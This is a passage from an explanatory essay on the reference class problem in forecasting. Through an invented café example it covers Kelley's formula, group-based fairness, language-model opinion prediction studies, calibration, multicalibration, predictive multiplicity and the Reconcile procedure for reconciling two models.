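The formula also uses only the number of teas Ana ordered, not when she ordered them. It gives the same forecast whether the coffee was her first order a year ago or her latest one this morning. That is sensible if her visits are exchangeable, but if she has been switching from one drink to the other, her recent orders should count for more.

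### Kelley's result

Psychologists who design tests use the same formula. Brennan and Lee (2022) present it in a form that the American statistician Truman Kelley published in 1947:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. For a record of n orders, reliability equals n/(n + k), so Ana's four orders have a reliability of 0.5 if k is 4 and 0.1 if k is 36.

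Brennan and Lee need to estimate an examinee's true score, which nobody knows, to work out how likely the examinee is to get the same result, pass or fail, on two versions of a test. An examiner can use either the observed score or Kelley's estimate in place of the true score.

Kelley's formula gives different estimates for two people with the same score if their groups have different averages. Suppose two customers have each ordered tea three times in four, and the owner knows one only as a student and the other only as an evening visitor. With k = 4, the forecast is 0.525 for the student and 0.675 for the evening visitor.

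A simpler, invented café shows why. Every customer is either a tea lover, who orders tea 75% of the time, or a coffee lover, who orders it 25% of the time. One in ten students and seven in ten evening visitors are tea lovers, so the groups' averages are again 0.30 and 0.60. The chance of ordering tea exactly three times in four visits is 42% for a tea lover and about 5% for a coffee lover.

| | Tea lovers with three teas in four | Coffee lovers with three teas in four | Share of both who order tea next time |
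|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 students | 42 | 42 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 evening visitors | 295 | 14 | 0.73 |

Half of the students with this record are coffee lovers who happened to order tea more often than usual. Coffee lovers are so common among students that many of them will have an unlikely run of teas. Among evening visitors, nearly everyone with the same record is a tea lover. An owner who ignored the groups would expect both sets of customers to order alike next time, and couldn't explain why they didn't.

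The example also shows a weakness in the formula. Even with the best k for each group, it gives 0.45 for the students and 0.68 for the evening visitors, instead of 0.50 and 0.73. Kelley assumed that the best estimate rises in a straight line with the observed score, but here it doesn't because there are two distinct kinds of customer. Brennan (2022) argues that this assumption seems innocuous but conflicts with some traditional assumptions and results of test theory. The groups still need different forecasts, since that conclusion comes from simple counts in the table and doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption.

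### Is it fair to treat equal records differently?

Many people would object to this method in settings other than a café. An article on school ratings in Radical Statistics (2019) defines a procedure as unfair if it tends to give one group higher scores than another even when their true scores are the same. Kelley's estimate is unfair by this definition. Suppose a student and an evening visitor would both order tea on 60% of visits in the long run. With k = 4, their forecasts after four orders will average 0.45 for the student and 0.60 for the evening visitor. The difference comes entirely from what other people in their groups order.

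The statistical reply is that ignoring the groups makes the forecasts wrong in a predictable way. In the earlier example, the two customers each ordered tea three times out of four, so the owner might forecast their raw share of 0.75 for both. People with the student's record order tea next time only 52.5% of the time, so this forecast is 22.5 points too high for them. It is 7.5 points too high for people with the evening visitor's record. If the owner instead shrinks both records towards the base rate, she forecasts 0.575 for both, which is 5 points too high for the students and 10 points too low for the evening visitors.

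The objector wants people with the same true rate to get the same forecast on average, while the statistician wants people with the same forecast to make the choice equally often. No forecast can meet both demands unless the groups have the same average or the records are so long that luck no longer matters.

The reply is convincing about accuracy, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of the mistakes. Two candidates might both score 70 on a job test with a reliability of 0.8, one from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 65. Kelley's estimates are 66 and 69, so an employer who requires 68 will hire only the candidate from the higher-scoring group. That candidate may well be more likely to succeed in the job. But the other had the same test score and was rejected because of other people's scores, which she couldn't change.

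The employer can reduce the conflict by using a longer test. Doubling the test's length raises its reliability to about 0.89 and cuts the gap between the two estimates from 3 points to less than 2. The café's owner doesn't need more evidence, because making the wrong drink costs a euro or two and nobody loses a job. When people compete for something that matters to them, there is a good case for paying for more evidence about each person before relying on the group average. The appeals court in the Shonubi case went further and demanded specific evidence.

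### Purchase histories and coupons

Shops want to know whether a customer's past purchases predict more than demographics do. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, put a monetary value on each kind of information. They imagined a seller who could send every household the same coupon or choose a different one for each. A generous coupon is wasted on people who would have bought anyway, so the seller gains by knowing how each household responds to price.

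Rossi and colleagues built a statistical model that gave each household its own tastes and let the average taste depend on demographics. A household's purchases then moved its estimated tastes away from the average for its demographics. The owner does the same when she starts from a class average and adjusts it using Ana's orders. The researchers also compared sellers with different amounts of information, including one who knew a household's long purchase history and the conditions at the time, one who knew only its past choices, and one who knew only a single purchase.

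Coupons targeted using even a rather short purchase history brought in 2.5 times as much extra profit as identical coupons for everyone. A single observed purchase was enough to make the gain 50% larger than that from blanket coupons. Demographics were of limited value for targeting. Later work on personalised prices has found the same pattern, and some policies based on demographics alone earned less than a blanket coupon.

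These are differences in profit, not accuracy. As with the pot of tea, information raises profit only when it changes a decision, so a gain of 2.5 times doesn't mean the forecasts were 2.5 times as good. But the result fits a café where k is small. Households that look alike on paper can have very different tastes, and even one purchase reveals something about them.

### Predicting opinions from other opinions

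Ana's past orders and a household's purchases are records of the same choice the forecaster wants to predict. A record of other choices is harder to use. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's opinions from their opinions on other issues. They used data from Debate.org, a site where users voted on one another's debates between 2007 and 2018, and turned the votes of 5,775 users into statements such as "I agree with the following: Euthanasia should be legal". The models had to predict the latest fifth of each user's stances, 26,852 in all.

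The models predicted each stance with no information about the user, with the user's demographic profile, with the user's earlier stances, or with both the profile and the stances. Malone and colleagues removed earlier stances that were almost the same as the one to predict. They scored the predictions by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to "agree" and "disagree" however common each is. Random guessing scores about 50. The table shows averages over nine models.

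| Topic | No information | Demographics | Past stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sport | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

Demographics and past stances were about equally useful overall, and combining them was only slightly better than using either alone. Demographics improved predictions a good deal for religion and politics but little for sport, and made them slightly worse for entertainment. Malone and colleagues suggest that beliefs about religion and politics are tied to social identity, while tastes in sport and entertainment come more from personal experience.

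That may be right, but the profiles listed each user's political and religious outlook, such as "libertarian" or "agnostic", as well as age, sex, education and income. A profile that says "agnostic" largely reveals the answer when the model has to predict whether that person thinks a god created the universe. The high scores for religion therefore don't show that a forecaster could do as well from age or income.

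The models were also weak forecasters. All nine were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek families. The best, Phi-4, reached 63.5 with both kinds of information. Scores mostly fell when the models had more than 50 past stances to work from. Extra evidence shouldn't hurt a forecaster who weighs it properly, so the fall reflects the models' trouble with long inputs. A stronger model might predict much better from the same record. Malone and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models and had no human forecasters for comparison.

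### When a group profile works as a name tag

A model can also seem to have learned about groups when it has learned about individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict how particular people would rate a text. They used about 147,000 ratings, from 2,614 people in the United States, of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. Some versions of the model were given only the text. Others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identity number for the rater, or both.

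Demographics somewhat improved the model's predictions of new ratings by people in its training data. The identity number improved them far more, and adding demographics to the number brought no further gain. Orlikowski and colleagues then tested the model on people who were not in the training data, and demographics made almost no difference. If the model had learned how age or education affects ratings, demographics should have improved these predictions too.

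To find out what the model had learned instead, they separated raters whose combination of attributes was unique from raters who shared theirs with many others. The gains from demographics came mainly from the unique raters. Each of their profiles identified a single person, so the model could use how that person had rated other texts. In the terms used for Ana, the model had narrowed the reference class to one person and was using that person's own record.

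Anyone evaluating such a forecast should therefore test it on people the forecaster has never seen. The experiments covered four attributes and mostly used one small model, though a smaller test with Mistral 7B gave a similar pattern. They don't rule out that a more capable model, or one given more detailed profiles, could learn real differences between groups.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested predictions for new people, but gave the model some of each person's past ratings. The model, Google's open Gemma 2, then predicted the rest. In other versions, it read the person's demographics, or a short description of the person's values that another model had written from the same past ratings. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the best descriptions.

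On the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, harmful chatbot replies and moral judgements, the past ratings gave the model the most useful information. The written descriptions kept more than 70% of it. Demographics, available for three of the four datasets, generally added little except on political opinions, because those profiles included party affiliation.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by which of a small number of value descriptions best predicted their past ratings. With only two such groups, the model kept 51% of the useful information in the political survey and 60% in the ratings of chatbot replies. These groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping did. A forecaster who has some record of each person can therefore build reference classes from behaviour instead of age, sex or education. The owner could group customers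 who order alike, but she could place Ana in a group only after seeing some of her orders.

### Individuals, groups and populations

Demographics can improve forecasts about many people together even when they do little to improve forecasts about individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared the two tasks on the same three collections of texts, which many people had rated as offensive or not. They prompted nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters, and trained four smaller ones.

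Adding the rater's demographics barely changed the prompted models' balanced accuracy on single ratings, which rose from 58.7% to about 58.9%, and it made the trained models slightly worse. But demographics clearly helped when Wang and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over all the raters of a text and compared the average with the share who actually found it offensive. The prompted models' average squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.132, and to 0.128 when the models also had to reason about how the rater's background might matter. The improvement for demographic groups was smaller but still visible.

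Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each rating into a part that the text and the rater's demographics predict and a part specific to the rater. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the rater-specific part by n, but the difference between groups remains. In the café example, if the owner forecasts 0.40 for a student instead of 0.30, her expected Brier score is 0.22 instead of 0.21, which is hardly worse. If she forecasts the share of tea among 100 students, her average squared error with 0.40 is 0.0121, nearly six times the 0.0021 she would get with 0.30. The group average carries the same information in both tasks, but individual variation accounts for most of the error when she forecasts for one student and largely cancels out over 100.

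Individual differences among the raters were large. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text. Raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups.

Part of the improvement for whole populations came from correcting the models' overestimate of agreement. Without demographics, the models predicted that 37% of the texts would draw objections from fewer than one person in ten, but only 17% did. Including details about particular raters reduced the predicted share to about 26%, apparently because the details signaled that people differ. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the models captured how the groups differ. The study also gave the models no past ratings by the same person, so it doesn't show how much demographics would add to a personal record.

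### How people weigh the two kinds of evidence

People often pay too little attention to the group, which is the opposite of the error in stereotyping. In an experiment reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants that interviewers had written short descriptions of 100 people. Some participants heard that 30 of the people were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and others heard the reverse. All the participants then read five descriptions and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful man of 45 who cared little for politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

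On average, participants put the probability at 50% when they believed that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and at 55% when they believed that 70 were. Under Bayes's rule, the difference should have been much larger, because the change in the base rate multiplies the odds by (7/3)², or about 5.4, regardless of the description. If 50% is correct for a given description with 30 engineers, then about 84% is correct for the same description with 70.

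When participants had no description, they correctly answered 30% or 70%. But when they read a description that Kahneman and Tversky had written to be uninformative, they answered about 50% in both conditions, as if the description had cancelled the information about the group. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In the owner's terms, these participants set k close to zero even though the personal record contained nothing useful.

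Later researchers found that the effect depends on how the problem is presented. Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank reported in 1988 that participants paid much more attention to the base rate when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. Kahneman and Tversky's participants had only been told that the selection was random, and may not have taken this into account. In a 1996 review, Jonathan Koehler argued that people usually give base rates some weight, and that the best weight outside the laboratory is often unclear. The base rate is simple when it is the proportion of engineers in a known set of 100 files. Someone who meets Jack at a party faces the reference class problem, because they must first decide which group to treat him as a random member of.

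People can also give the group too much weight, even when they know a person's record well. Spieß and Bekkering (2020), in *Predicting Choice Behavior of Group Members*, asked 26 participants to predict which of four vases each of eight cartoon characters would choose. Participants saw every character make 50 choices. Four characters had the same logo on their shirts, and four had no logo. The two sets had mirror-image preferences, so the characters with logos were no more alike than the rest. A participant who weighed the evidence correctly would have used the same k for both sets.

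But participants' predictions for the characters with logos were more similar to one another than their predictions for the other characters were. They were also closer to the average of the set, relative to each character's own preferences. After 50 choices the group should hardly matter, since its weight would be only 7% even with k = 4.

The evidence is weak because the experiment was small and the effect appears only in the comparison. Neither the greater distance from the individual's preferences nor the smaller distance from the group's was statistically significant on its own. The scoring may also have obscured the result. Participants had to name each character's most likely choice, but Spieß and Bekkering scored them by comparing how often they named each vase with how often the character chose it. A participant who always named the character's favourite would therefore have scored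 as inaccurate despite making the best guesses.

Spieß and Bekkering then added two new characters, one with the logo and one without, to see whether participants would apply what they had learned about the group to strangers. They found no sign that the logo made a difference. Only one of the 26 participants reported noticing any pattern in the characters' preferences.

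## Checking forecasts made about many people

If Ana orders tea, the owner still can't tell whether 0.30 or 0.60 was the right forecast. Tea was twice as likely under 0.60, so the order is weak evidence for that forecast, but tea was also quite possible under 0.30. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 1.

The owner can learn more from many outcomes. Suppose she forecasts a 0.30 chance of ordering tea for each of 100 customers who choose independently. If she is right, about 30 will order tea, give or take five. If 60 do, the count is more than six standard deviations too high, and she has to give up the forecast. But a count of 30 would not show that 0.30 was right for each customer, because some may always order tea and others never.

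### Four kinds of calibration

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. Dawid describes four increasingly strict kinds, using the example of a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening. In the example in the table's last column, wet and dry days alternate and the forecaster says 50% every time.

| Kind of calibration | Days on which the average forecast must match the frequency of rain | Does "always 50%" pass? |
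|---|---|---|
| Overall | All days | Yes |
| By stated probability | All days with the same forecast | Yes |
| By subset | Any set of days chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day | No |
| By information | Any set of days chosen using what the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays after two wet days | No |

The strictest kind of check catches mistakes that the others miss. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A forecaster who always says 50% will pass a check on every second day, or on any other set of dates fixed in advance. She will fail a check on the days that follow rain, which she could identify when she made her forecasts, because it rains on 80% of them.

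Dawid thinks it is fair to demand all four kinds, because a forecaster who believes her own probabilities must be certain that she will pass in the long run. If she fails, something she was certain of did not happen, and that discredits her forecasts.

In the café, a model that uses only student status is calibrated overall and at each probability it states, because it predicts for students and non-students the rate at which each group orders tea. But it predicts 635 teas for evening visitors, who actually order 900. An owner who knows when her customers come in could avoid that error.

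Calibration is useful even to someone who doubts that individual risks exist. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* proves that if forecasts are calibrated on each set of cases with the same stakes, a decision-maker can work out her total gain or loss in advance. If the owner starts a pot early for all 1,500 evening visitors, she wastes one for each visitor who wants coffee. The student model predicts 865 wasted pots. A model that uses only the time of the visit correctly predicts 600, though it doesn't identify which visitors will want coffee.

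### Risks that depend on what the forecaster knows

Dawid showed in 1982 that calibration by information almost determines the forecasts. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, the gap between their forecasts shrinks towards zero as the cases accumulate. In his simplest example, forecasters know only an offender's score, which puts him in one of nine risk categories. A forecaster then has to give everyone in a category the same probability, which must match that category's rate of reoffending.

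Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, treat this result as a solution to the reference class problem. Dawid himself is more cautious, and concludes that the result does not establish a definitive risk for any single person. It holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change her figures for Ana and any finite number of other people and still pass the check.

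The result also holds only for the information used. For the café's students, the right forecast is 0.30 without the time of each visit, and 0.55 or 0.297 with it, depending on the time. The forecasts that use the time average 0.30 over all students, so they are consistent with the single forecast of 0.30.

The result also doesn't show how to find the right forecasts, which Dawid says are typically not computable. No rule for turning past weather into forecasts can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. Suppose it rains on every day for which the rule gives a probability below one half, and on no other day. Anyone who knows the rule can then pick out the days with low forecasts and see that they were not calibrated, because it rained on all of those days.

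Detailed descriptions leave few cases for checking each forecast, so Dawid suggests that courts might use only a few simple attributes, perhaps ones listed in a statute. A prisoner could still appeal by arguing that the list leaves out something relevant to his case.

### Consistency with many classes at once

Nobody can test every subset that the available information picks out, but a forecaster can test a long list of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, by Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert, gives a definition for this purpose. A model, here, is any rule that gives each person a probability. It is ε-consistent with a reference class if

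|average forecast in the class − frequency in the class| ≤ ε

A model is multicalibrated for a list of classes if it is ε-consistent with every class on the list. The term comes from a 2018 paper by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who also showed how to build such a model. The forecaster looks for a class with which her model is inconsistent, adds the gap to the forecast of everyone in it, and repeats until she finds no more. The amount of data she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a long list requires little more data than a short one. She also needs more data if the smallest class is rarer. Multicalibration concerns only the classes on the list, whereas Salmon's homogeneity rules out every relevant division of a class.

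Suppose the café's owner wants a model that is consistent with students and with evening visitors to within 0.01. She starts from the student model. Its average forecast for evening visitors is 0.423, but the frequency is 0.60, so she adds 0.177 to the forecast for every evening visitor. This raises Ana's probability from 0.30 to 0.48. The model is now consistent with both classes, because so few students come in the evening that the change barely affects the average forecast for students.

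If the owner starts from the time model instead, she has to lower its forecasts for students by 0.067, which reduces Ana's probability from 0.60 to 0.53. The adjusted model is also consistent with both classes. If the owner uses the recorded frequencies for everyone else, she can give the 20 evening students any probability from 0 to 1 without breaking the 0.01 limit in either class, because 20 people are too few to move the average of 1,500 or 2,000 by that much. Consistency with these two classes therefore does not limit the forecast for Ana.

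### Equally accurate models that disagree

Machine learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity, when models with about the same accuracy give different predictions for the same people. In a large medical test, reported in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,000 neural networks to classify five kinds of medical image. For each kind of image, they used four network designs and trained 50 copies of each. The 50 copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

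Except for two networks, the tests gave no evidence that any copy was worse than the best copy of its design. But copies of one design gave different results for 1.2% of the blood cell images, and copies of another did so for 50% of the breast ultrasounds, so some patients' diagnoses would depend on a random number.

The 50% figure needs some care, because an image counts as disputed even if only one of the 50 copies disagrees with the rest. Copies described as "equally accurate" may also have differed in accuracy, with too few images to show it. In one set of ultrasound networks, the measured accuracies differed by as much as 16%, and the test still didn't find a statistically reliable difference. More accurate networks generally disagreed less. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a larger version of one design, its accuracy on ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images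 on which all copies agreed rose by about 13 percentage points. All 50 copies still got some images wrong in the same way, so agreement did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

Simpler tools also give conflicting results. Chang and colleagues describe a 2012 study of three validated scores for the risk of coronary heart disease. Doctors recommend aspirin to patients at high risk but not to those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive it, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. The scores' designers used similar risk factors but derived the scores from different groups of people.

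### Can neural networks find the right class?

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that some neural networks avoid the problem. An ordinary statistical model with thousands of attributes either uses them all and fits the noise, or drops many and loses some that matter. Buchholz thinks that large networks can avoid this choice when the data describe many cases in great detail. The detail narrows the reference class, and the many cases make its statistics reliable, as Reichenbach wanted.

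Buchholz relies on a surprising finding about large networks. As a network grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the usual account of overfitting predicts. The error is high when the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, but if the network keeps growing, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. One explanation is that the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, tends to find simple solutions. It keeps the attributes that improve predictions, because dropping them would increase the errors, and gives the others weights close to zero. Buchholz argues that the network has then found a class defined by all the relevant attributes and no others.

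He limits the claim to certain settings with very detailed data, such as image recognition. He also concedes that training can stop at an inferior solution, and that slight changes to an image can make some networks misclassify it.

Roth and Tolbert reply in a footnote that equally accurate networks often disagree, which they consider strong evidence against his view. The medical networks support this reply. They were copies with the same data, design and training method, so they should have agreed if that method reliably found the right class.

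Competing classes hardly matter in the blood cell example, which Buchholz could point to, because an image of a blood cell nearly always shows what kind of cell it is. Networks of one design were right 99% of the time and rarely disagreed. But even a very detailed café record might not contain whatever makes Ana want tea this evening.

### Reconciling two models

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can still produce calibrated forecasts by using past results and some randomness. Alvaro Sandroni later extended this result to every test that a forecaster with the true probabilities would be guaranteed to pass. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes this as a weakness of testing one forecaster at a time. Comparing two forecasters works better. If one forecasts 0.30 and the other 0.60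 for the same large group of people, at least one must be wrong, and the outcomes will show which.

Roth and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Reconcile. The user chooses ε, the smallest gap between two forecasts that matters, and α, the smallest share of the population that matters.

1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than ε. Stop if these people make up less than a share α of the population.
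2. Separate those for whom model A gives the higher probability from those for whom model B does. Otherwise opposite disagreements could cancel out in the averages.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the actual frequency. Select the model and group for which the squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is largest.
4. Add that gap to the model's forecast for everyone in the group, and return to step 1.

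Each correction lowers the model's Brier score by a known amount. If a person's forecast is f and the outcome is y, adding Δ to the forecast reduces the squared error by

(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The procedure chose the correction Δ to equal the average of y − f over the group, so the average reduction in squared error within the group is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the group is a share μ of the population, the model's Brier score falls by μΔ².

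As long as the procedure continues, at least one of the two groups contains a share α/2 of the population. The models' averages there are more than ε apart, so at least one model is wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting the larger error lowers a Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. The procedure also rounds its corrections, which can halve the gain to αε²/16. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the procedure must stop. If the models start with scores B₁ and B₂, then

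number of rounds ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much they record about each person. For two models with Brier scores of 0.1 that must agree to within 0.05 on 95% of people, the bound is 25,600 rounds. Roth and Tolbert give 800 for the same case because they leave out the constant factors. On the same basis, they estimate that outcomes for about 34,000 people would be enough data.

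In practice the procedure stops much sooner. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, reoffending and credit risk. It finished within seven rounds every time, although the bounds ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. Both models became more accurate, and in nearly all cases the disagreement fell to zero.

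### The café's two models

The owner can apply this to the student model and the time model. Suppose she cares only about gaps of more than 0.05 in groups of at least 100 customers. She corrects each combination of forecasts separately, a variant that Roth and colleagues also describe.

| Group | Customers | Student model | Time model | Recorded frequency | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers, other times | 6,520 | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.385 | Student model to 0.385 |
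| Students, other times | 1,980 | 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.297 | Time model to 0.297 |
| Other customers, evening | 1,480 | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.601 | Student model to 0.601 |
| Students, evening | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | None |

The clearest error is in the forecasts for the 1,480 evening visitors who are not students. The student model predicted that 629 of them would order tea, but 889 did, and a gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance. Once the owner has made all three corrections, the models' forecasts differ by about 0.02 or less for 9,980 of the 10,000 customers.

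The corrected models' forecasts still differ by 0.30 for the 20 evening students, including Ana. The 11 teas in these students' 20 orders are evidence against the student model's forecast of 0.30, because a group with that true frequency would order 11 or more teas only about 2% of the time. But 11 teas would be unsurprising if the true frequency were 0.45 or 0.60, so the record cannot confirm the time model's forecast of 0.60. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the models' Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.2319 and 0.2320. Replacing 0.30 with 0.55 for all 20 students would improve the student model's score by only about 0.0001.

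With a tolerance of 0.1, the standard version of the procedure would correct the forecasts for all 1,500 evening visitors together, raising the student model's forecast for Ana from 0.30 to 0.48. This would reduce the disagreement about her, but the change is questionable because almost all the evidence for it comes from people who are not students.

The owner should also repeat the comparison with new customers. She calculated both models' forecasts from the same 10,000 orders, so the time model was bound to fit her evening visitors well. Roth and colleagues require data that nobody used to build either model.

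### Does scale reduce the problem?

Two models can fit the data equally well but disagree about many people, which Roth and Tolbert call the reference class problem at scale. They argue that this problem, unlike the one about a single forecast, need not last, because these people form a class that can be used to show that one of the models is wrong. The café example supports them, since the disagreement shrank from 10,000 customers to 20. Predictive multiplicity persists in practice partly because researchers usually choose among models of one fixed form, while Reconcile can produce a model of any form.

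But two models can agree and both forecast poorly. If two owners forecast 0.40 for every customer, they have nothing to reconcile, although either could do better by considering the time of day. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. With more than two models, the order of reconciliation can also affect the result. In one test by Behzad and colleagues, one order gave an average squared error of 0.146 and another gave 0.155.

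Roth and colleagues also answer an objection about a man called Kasey. Suppose two models agree about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Their agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues reply that because there are few people like Kasey, a decision-maker can treat them better, by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever forecast favours them. The café's owner can easily do this for Ana. She could ask the 20 evening students what they want, or start a pot early for each of them. If she starts the pots early and 0.30 turns out to be right, she loses about 2 euros in total compared with waiting.

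This is a good answer if the organisation finds these people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests finding them with a "conflict ratio", which measures how much the predictions of similarly accurate models conflict for one person. The organisation can calculate this ratio before it knows the outcome.

If models disagree about 1% of people in a country of 60 million, that is 600,000 people, and expert panels for all of them would be expensive. These people are also unlikely to be a random 1%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research which found that predictions vary most between models near the point where a decision changes, and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Someone with an unusual combination of attributes could therefore be an unresolved case for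 a lender, an insurer and an employer, even if each has models that agree about 99% of people.
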